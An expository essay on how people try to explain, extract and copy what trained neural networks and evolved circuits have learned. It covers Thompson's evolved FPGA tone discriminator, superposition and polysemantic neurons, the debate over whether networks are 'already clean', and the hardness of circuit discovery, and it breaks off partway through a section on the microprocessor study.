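# Extracting, understanding and copying the knowledge in opaque learned systems

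## What it means to extract, understand or transfer what a system has learned

A system is opaque if anyone can inspect all its parts but nobody knows how those parts produce its behaviour. Trained neural networks are the most common example today. They translate, write software and play Go, and their makers can print out every number inside them, but usually can't explain how a network arrives at a given answer. Evolved systems are also opaque, including living organisms and the circuits and programs that engineers produce by imitating natural selection. Neural networks and evolved systems are both formed by many small corrections, so there are no plans to consult.

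People want different things from opaque learned systems. A physician might want to know what a diagnostic network trained on a million X-rays has learned that isn't in the textbooks. A company might want the same ability in a smaller, cheaper program and not care how it works. So there are three separate questions: whether people can understand how a system works, whether they can put what it has learned into a form they can use, and whether they can transfer its abilities to another system without understanding them.

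### Networks, training and evolution

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that repeats one small step. The step belongs to an artificial neuron, or unit. It takes in several numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Knowledge Discovery Based on Neural Networks*, an introductory article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares the weight to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells.

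Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before, and the last layer gives the answer. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, uses a small network of this kind that recognises handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which supply 784 input numbers. Two layers of 32 units each follow, then ten outputs, one per digit. The network has one weight per connection and one constant per unit, for a total of 26,506 adjustable numbers. After training on 60,000 labelled images, it classifies 96.7% of 10,000 other images correctly.

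The weights (a term that usually covers the constants too) stay the same for every image once training ends. The activations are the numbers the units output while the network processes a particular image, so they change from image to image. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, also have weights and activations, but far more of them. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes the weights of such a model as billions of parameters that contain its knowledge.

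Nobody normally chooses the weights by hand. They start as random numbers, and the answers are accordingly useless. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far the network's answers on a batch of examples lie from the correct ones. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each weight takes a small step against its slope:

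w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.001. Then comes the next batch. This is gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the batches are random samples. Progress can be abrupt. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained a small network with a variant of this method to sort satellite images into six kinds of land cover, and its accuracy jumped from 35.6% to 76.6% between the third update and the fourth. At no point does anyone tell such a network what a road looks like. The procedure only makes errors smaller.

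An evolutionary algorithm improves designs through random variation and selection, without using slopes. An engineer represents candidate designs, such as circuit wirings, as strings of symbols and starts with a random population of them. A program scores each candidate on the task, keeps the better ones, copies them with random changes, often splices two of them together, and scores the offspring. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. Because the method needs only a score, it works even on physical hardware. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used it on hardware to evolve a circuit that tells two tones apart. Biological evolution also works through variation and selection, but nobody chooses what it selects for.

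### Every number, and still no explanation

A trained network's weights and architecture (the plan of layers and connections) fully specify what it will do on every possible input, as Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. A patient person could recompute any answer with pencil and paper, but working through the multiplications would bring them no closer to knowing why the network calls a particular image a cat.

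Lillicrap and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines perfectly well. After training, the students also have all the network's weights and operations, but nobody can do more than point to these when explaining how it separates cats from dogs or chooses one Go move over another. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that brains are similar, with learning rules much simpler than what the learning produces. An earlier neuroscience paper, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which experimenters know every connection in a network, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole history of training.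 Even then, what it would mean to understand the network is still an open question.

Even a machine that can take in all of a network's weights at once seems to recover only part of what the network has learned. In November 2026, Goworek and colleagues trained small networks to play simple games and gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the weights, some seventeen thousand numbers per network, with no tools and no way to run anything. Astra recovered where things were but mostly missed how the games worked. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in three runs out of three, but it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 networks of about 125,000 weights and got similarly mixed results. The model correctly worked out that one network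 had received about three training updates. But it mistook a satellite-image network with 99.57% accuracy for one that classifies animal photographs, and gave the name "frog" to an output favoured by a feature that responds most strongly to trees. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, so the exact pattern may not hold up.

Size alone does not seem to explain the difficulty. Goworek and colleagues also had Astra write a network to play the arcade game Breakout by choosing its 20,486 weights directly. Two AI models asked to translate those weights into ordinary code both produced short programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The comparison is a little unfair, because these models could analyse the weights with Python and the models reading trained networks could not. But the networks are also very different. Astra worked out a strategy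 before setting any weights and left all but 815 of them at zero, whereas training sets nearly all the weights and does not start from a strategy that could be recovered.

### What counts as knowledge

A system's knowledge can be defined operationally, without making a claim about minds, as whatever in it lets it respond correctly to new cases. The cases must be new because a table listing the right answers for 60,000 training images would get all of those images right but couldn't classify any others.

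In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) remark that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how the model could change its form and keep its knowledge. They prefer a more abstract view, in which the knowledge is the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. Copying the weights also copies the mapping, but a system that reproduces only the mapping may work quite differently inside.

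*Knowledge Discovery Based on Neural Networks* describes a stricter usage alongside the broad one, in which a network has discovered knowledge only if people can put that knowledge into a form they understand. By that standard, most of what a modern language model can do would not count as knowledge, which seems too strict. It is better to treat putting knowledge into human-readable form as a further step that may not always be possible.

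Representations lie between a system's weights and its behaviour. A representation is the way a system encodes some property of its input in its internal state. In Astra's hand-written Breakout network, the activations of two units represent which way the ball is moving, and those of four others represent the column where it is predicted to land. No unit represents the bricks, and they don't affect how the network plays. Nobody studying a trained network starts with a list of what its units represent.

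### Knowing more than one can tell

People are opaque in a similar way, even to themselves. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and called this tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) is the fullest early statement of the idea. A cyclist can ride with no idea, or an entirely wrong one, of how she keeps her balance. Most people can recognize a friend at a glance, yet any description they give of the friend's face would fit millions of others. For experimental support, Polanyi pointed to the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not correctly identify them when questioned.

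Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. The teacher's instructions always leave a gap, he said, and the pupil closes it by discovering something the teacher could not say. He granted that careful study of a cyclist's movements might reveal how she balances, and claimed only that she can ride without anyone having found out. On this version, tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has yet put into words, and extracting it remains possible in principle. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi went further and held that wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable, because people must rely on tacit understanding to apply any rule.

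Computer scientists ran into this problem in practice in the 1970s, when they built expert systems, which are programs that reason from if-then rules supplied by human specialists. The specialists were poor at supplying these rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that much of an expert's knowledge is private because the expert is unable, rather than unwilling, to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." The difficulty of getting rules from specialists became known as the knowledge-acquisition problem.

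Feigenbaum was more hopeful than Polanyi. His example was PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease that ran on 55 rules his engineers drew from one physiologist in under 50 hours of interviews. One rule supports a diagnosis of emphysema with strength 0.9 based on four findings, including at least mild airway obstruction and a total lung capacity at or above 110% of the predicted value. No medical textbook contained these rules. To get them, the engineers worked through 100 patient cases, tested each draft of the rules on further cases and brought the wrong diagnoses back to the physiologist, who was sometimes surprised or frustrated by the gaps. On 150 cases not used to develop the rules, the program and the expert agreed roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a near miss in severity counted as agreement.

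That is impressive, but comparing diagnoses tests only the conclusions. It cannot show whether the physiologist reasons with anything like those 55 rules.

### Five operations and their tests

"Extract", "understand" and "transfer" cover at least five things someone might do with an opaque system, each with its own standard of success.

| Operation | Test of success | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
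| Explaining the mechanism | The explanation is faithful: it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the system's internal parts | A plausible account fits the outputs but gives the wrong prediction when someone disables a unit |
| Stating the knowledge for people | People who receive the statement perform better | The rules are correct and nobody can apply them |
| Copying the whole | The copy behaves identically, mistakes included | The copy lacks something the original depended on |
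| Moving a part | The part does its job in the new host | The part needs signals that the new host does not provide |
| Training another system to imitate | Fidelity: the imitator matches the original on inputs outside its training | The match holds only on the training examples |

Researchers can easily run one of these tests and report the result of another. The programs that matched Astra's Breakout network in 49,189 positions have perfect fidelity on those positions, but the match does not directly test the explanation they suggest, in which four units predict where the ball will land. A direct test would disable those units and check whether the paddle loses its aim in the way the explanation predicts. Copying and imitation are just as easy to confuse. Duplicating a file of weights yields the same network without any training. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs,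 which yields a different network that resembles the teacher more or less closely.

Researchers skip the test with human beings more often than any other. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano of 273 studies that use rules, logic or similar symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, found few experiments with human subjects. So when someone extracts rules from a network, there is usually no evidence on whether the rules help anyone.

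Cycling shows that the tests can give very different results. Polanyi gives the rule for staying upright: a rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius r proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. The rule explains balance well, predicting that at double the speed the same tilt calls for a curve of four times the radius. But it is useless as instruction, and no one has learned to ride by memorising it. A child who has practised for a week passes the performance test but cannot state the formula. Some explicit instructions work better. In Polanyi's other example, a learner memorises a driving manual and tries to follow it at the wheel, and skill gradually replaces the text. It is hard to tell from a correct statement alone whether it will help people, so someone has to try it on them.

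## An evolved circuit that was analysed and only partly explained

Adrian Thompson's tone circuit can be specified completely in 1,800 bits, far fewer than even the small digit-reading network needs, and it does only one job. It should therefore be among the easiest opaque systems to understand. Thompson and a colleague studied it patiently and worked out most of what happens inside, but not the step that does the timing.

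### How Thompson evolved it

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire by loading bits into its memory. The chip had a 64 × 64 grid of cells, each linked to its four neighbours and able to compute any logical function of two inputs. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output. Eighteen bits per cell set what the cell computes and where its signals go, so a string of 1,800 bits, called the genotype, describes a whole circuit.

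The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave (a signal that jumps between high and low) from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) explains that an engineer would count the clock ticks between wave peaks and get ten times as many for the slower tone. Thompson supplied no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in under 5 nanoseconds, but the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells that fast could not distinguish such slow signals.

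He started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst to get a reading. The score was

fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ · Σ(readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ · Σ(readings at 10 kHz)|

A circuit therefore scores well if its average output differs a lot between the two tones, in either direction. The constants are nearly equal (k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973), and Thompson tuned them so that a circuit that only connected its input to its output would score zero. Without that correction, these useless circuits scored above zero because of slight measurement effects, and evolution got stuck on them. The score also had to reward very small improvements. Earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1 had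 failed.

Each generation kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. The program spliced two parents together with probability 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. The best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
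|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | Steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
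| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

The first winner had no ability, and its score came from noise. Between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the high and low outputs swapped over, which did not affect the score because it depended only on the size of the difference, not its sign. Thompson remarks that the waveforms along the way would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors with high amplification, and it behaves like a clean on-off switch only if the designer follows certain rules, which the score did not reward.

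### Cells with no wire to the output

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced the wiring and found that only about half the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at 0 or 1), tested the circuit again, and left the clamp in place if performance held up. A few cells each had so little influence that the automatic tests missed it, and the loss in performance became obvious only after the program had clamped them all. To check those cells, he watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

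Some of the 32 cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no path to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner did little harm, adding stray pulses or a short delay before the output switched. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right badly damaged performance, even though no other cell used the result it computed. Two working signals passed through that cell on their way elsewhere. In 1996 Thompson could only suggest that the grey cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

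### Moving it and warming it

If the circuit relied on effects like these, it might work only where it had evolved. Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of perfect fitness, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region got worse, but a different one worked perfectly.

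The circuit also worked reliably only within a limited temperature range. During evolution the chip's case stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below about 1.6 kHz, which left plenty of margin around the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. Heating or cooling the chip shifted those boundaries. When Thompson warmed it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, and he thought it unreasonable to expect more.

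Later work suggests that Thompson's chip was not unusual in this respect. Xilinx discontinued the model soon after his experiment, and manufacturers stopped publishing the format of their configuration bits, which largely halted this kind of research for two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and copied it to three others of the same model. Two produced no output and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving hardware by direct bitstream manipulation of a modern FPGA*, repeated Thompson's experiment on modern hardware and also got a working tone discriminator. The bits of such a circuit can be copied exactly, but some of what makes it work is in the physical chip and is not copied with them. Geoffrey Hinton distinguishes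 knowledge tied to particular hardware from knowledge that can be copied, and these circuits belong to the first kind.

### What the later analysis found

Engineers can usually explain a machine by saying what each part does, because its designers divided the work among the parts. Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, warn that an evolved system may have no clear division into functional parts. The question "what is this part for?" may then have no answer, and they recommend narrower questions, such as whether the circuit will keep behaving properly.

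They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram, which they divided into three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contained several loops in which a gate's output affects its own input. Loops running without a clock break the rules of digital design, so they didn't expect the diagram to capture everything. Many of the gates are of types such as AND and OR, in which one input can determine the output regardless of the other. (A 0 going into an AND gate always gives 0.) Because of these gates, a high input to the circuit breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds all the gates there settle at fixed values, which they keep until the input goes low. Part C is built around a switch that feeds its own output back to itself while the input is high, so it holds its last value, which is also the output of the whole circuit.

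Thompson and Layzell then tried single pulses in place of continuous tones. The output changes only when the input falls from high to low. If the input has been high for 50 microseconds, as in the 10 kHz tone, the output goes high. After 500 microseconds, as in the 1 kHz tone, it goes low. The output reaches the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. So the circuit measures how long the input stayed high, regardless of how long it was low.

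The circuit appears to do nothing during the pulse, which is strange because timing something normally requires a process that runs in the meantime, such as falling sand or a ticking counter. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity in several ways. Power consumption dropped to its idle level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and none showed any activity. They also built a detector from two of the chip's own cells to catch spikes too short to see from outside, and it detected none.

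Rebuilding the circuit didn't work either. A computer simulation could not tell the tones apart with any of the delays and stray capacitances tried, though, like the original, it settled within a few tens of nanoseconds. A version made from separate small chips with matched relative delays also failed. Both reconstructions followed the logic diagram, so the original circuit must have depended on some physical property of its chip that the diagram leaves out.

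The evolutionary record was more helpful. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillates at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillates at the slower rate, but the two have identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell doesn't use.

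Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit. When the pulse ends, the loops become active again and part A starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds to produce a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell were able to simulate this stage.

The explanation also accounts for the grey cells. The result depends on the exact delays of the signals from A to B and C, and every grey cell is part of their path or next to it. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. This is decent evidence that the explanation is faithful, although the researchers already knew what interfering with the cells did, so it was not a prediction.

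They could not explain how the length of the pulse affects the state in which part A starts up. They guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges while the input is high. They had ruled out several other explanations, including circulating spikes, the chip's own heating and gates hovering between 0 and 1, but could not confirm the guess.

### "Nobody understands it"

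The circuit is famous as a device that nobody understands, which was a fair description in 1997. Davidson quotes Thompson saying, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." Thompson guessed that the feedback loops delayed the signal and mixed it with itself. The analysis two years later is strong evidence against this, since the loops are inactive during the pulse.

Later accounts of the circuit omit parts of the analysis. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports that "no one had the foggiest notion how it worked" and doesn't mention the later findings. It also states that disabling any one of five unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart, whereas Thompson had found that most of the damage came from a single cell. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by researchers in the field, attributes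 the effect of the unconnected cells to subtle electromagnetic coupling and leaves out the time delays. Some kind of coupling may well be how a neighbouring cell alters a delay, but Thompson and Layzell used the delays to explain why those particular cells mattered.

### A guarantee without a full explanation

Davidson asked Inman Harvey at Sussex and Pierre Marchal at the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology whether engineers could trust such a circuit. They agreed that engineers would have to establish its safety by exhaustive testing, and that if a chip passed under all likely conditions, how it worked inside would not matter.

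Testing can miss some faults, however, because even a simple system with feedback can run normally for a long time and then abruptly change its behaviour with no outside cause. Thompson's five-second tests could not have detected such a fault, and tests long enough to do so would have made evolution hopelessly slow. Thompson and Layzell could address the problem because they knew what a high input does. Each time the input goes high, which happens about a thousand times a second even for the slower tone, it forces the circuit into a stable logic state, so erratic behaviour has little chance to build up from one cycle to the next. They could therefore conclude that long-term failures of this kind were highly unlikely without knowing how the circuit measures time.

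## Why the inside of a trained network is hard to read

The missing step in Thompson's circuit depended on the physics of one chip. A neural network running as software has no such hidden physics, but it is hard to read for a different reason. Many of its units respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, a unit in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. For several years, their leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons.

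### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two numbers. It could give A and B one number each and drop C. Or it could give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120° between any two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's direction, which means it multiplies the two first numbers together, does the same with the two second numbers, and adds the products. It then applies a ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero.

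| Features active at value 1 | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it comes back perfectly. Two active features come back at half strength, and three cancel out. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.03% of cases (3 × 0.01² × 0.99, plus a one-in-a-million chance of all three). The total squared error then averages about 0.00015. Dropping C gives an average error of 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature is active half the time, sharing is slightly worse than dropping C, with an average error of 0.56 compared with 0.5. Sharing space therefore adds little error when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

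It also makes each number hard to interpret on its own. The second number here goes up with B, goes down with C and doesn't change with A. The possible savings are much larger in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks of this form,

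y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the feature values, the columns of W are the directions, and b is a list of constants. Gradient descent arrived at arrangements like the triangle without anyone building them in. The matrix WᵀW shows how much the features disturb each other. In the triangle it has 1 in each diagonal position and −0.5 everywhere else. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) revisits the model with equally important features and describes an intermediate case, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that they overlap, and still drops some of the others.

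Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to have superposition and a mix of clean and polysemantic neurons, but they were much less certain that the geometry, such as the triangles, would carry over.

### Features that are not single directions

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an online post, gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two features lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so they don't overlap, but they run along the diagonals instead of the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, yet both can be recovered perfectly. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, points out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which features the researcher chose. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) mixes two features if the features are x and y, but detects only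 one if the coordinate axes are rotated by 45°.

The triangle also assumes that a feature is a direction. There is a lot of evidence that networks represent many important features as directions, but they don't seem to represent all of them this way. For example, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, reports in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) that the days of the week form a circle in networks' activations and that colours form a curved surface.

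Whether a network represents something along a straight line or a curve matters when someone tries to change what it represents. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through points that match no day. Its midpoint is less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes this problem in a model of mountain car, a standard exercise with a weak car in a valley. The model represented the car's position along a curve rather than a single direction, even though position is just one number. Moving the activations in a straight line from one position to another took them through regions where the output became garbled. Some lines crossed the activation for an unrelated position, and the car appeared to teleport there. Following the curve avoided this.

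Sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for separating overlapping features, look for directions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* found that they can capture a curve, but each feature covers only part of it. A researcher who inspects the features one by one could easily miss that they belong together.

### The case that networks are already clean

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to create the superposition account, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field had misread its founding evidence. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread out into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination that later neurons would decode. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published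 circuit with the right structure. Cammarata also thinks there is a simpler explanation for the cat-and-car unit, which is that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

The essay's best evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons when researchers first studied it. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If running out of neurons caused superposition, the smallest networks should have had the most of it. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For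 example, a small network used one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network used several.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and later detects related things too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination arbitrary.

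For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools account for some of the change, but the definition of "one job" may also contribute. Cammarata says the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on how broadly one defines a concept.

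A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. The second model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues still found that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

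### What the replies dispute

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the switching-off test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is a lot of neurons to account for in order to explain one token, even if every one of them has a clear label.

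An older result also counts against the view that neurons are all one needs to look at. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at different angles, but with gaps between some of the angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder found features that fill those gaps. The paper is, by its own description, a very early report, and its examples don't show how common such features are.

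Part of the disagreement may be about where in the network superposition occurs. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer of neurons reads from a shared list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its results back to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. This seems plausible. The two stored numbers in the triangle don't pass through a ReLU until the network reads them out, so they are more like the stream than like neurons.

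In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, so it seems to mix unrelated concepts only when judged by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons were related to the fact.

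Other researchers doubt that any of this changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because they measure different things. Labelling each neuron does not come close to explaining how 286,000 of them produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

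### More than one explanation can fit

A researcher who has clearly labeled every part of a network might still be unable to settle on one explanation of the whole. Take XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answer in all four possible cases, so a researcher could only tell which one the network uses by looking inside it.

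Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the inside of a network shows which algorithm it uses. They trained networks on logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit (a set of connected parts that reproduces the network's behaviour) and then worked out what it computes. In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched for places in the network that carry it out, checking each match by changing activations.

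Both strategies gave more than one explanation. In one network trained on XOR, the first found 85 different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had more than 500 possible interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,000 explanations. The second strategy found several algorithms that passed its checks, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

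XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs, which rule out few candidate explanations. A richer task would rule out more, although a larger network also has more candidates to begin with. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations predict the same results for every change an engineer might make, either will do. But their predictions may differ on inputs nobody has tested, so relying on either one there is risky.

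### Searching for circuits

Finding even one good circuit can take too long. The digit-reading network described earlier has 64 units between its input and output, so there are 2⁶⁴ sets of units that might form a circuit. A computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 585 years to check them all. A better method might not need to check every set, and complexity theorists study when such methods can exist.

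Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many versions of circuit discovery, no method can be fast on every network, under standard assumptions. One version asks whether some circuit of at most a given size is enough, by itself, to produce the network's answer on one input. This version is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Many versions stay hard even if the network has only a few layers or the circuit is small, and many stay hard even if an approximate answer is good enough.

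These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, but they don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Programs routinely solve large practical cases of other NP-hard problems, because those cases have structure that the worst ones lack. Trained networks might have helpful structure too, but nobody has proved whether they do.

Researchers can also settle for a circuit that may not be the smallest possible. Thompson's clamping program stopped at 32 cells when it could find no more to clamp, without showing that 32 was the smallest possible number. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is easy to find a working circuit with at least one unit it can't do without. Suppose the units are removed one at a time in a fixed order. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point a removal breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range to search finds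 such a point in about 20 tests for a million units. The resulting circuit may be enormous and contain many units it doesn't need.

### Ordinary tools on a system that people understand

When an analysis gives a confusing result, the method may be to blame. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

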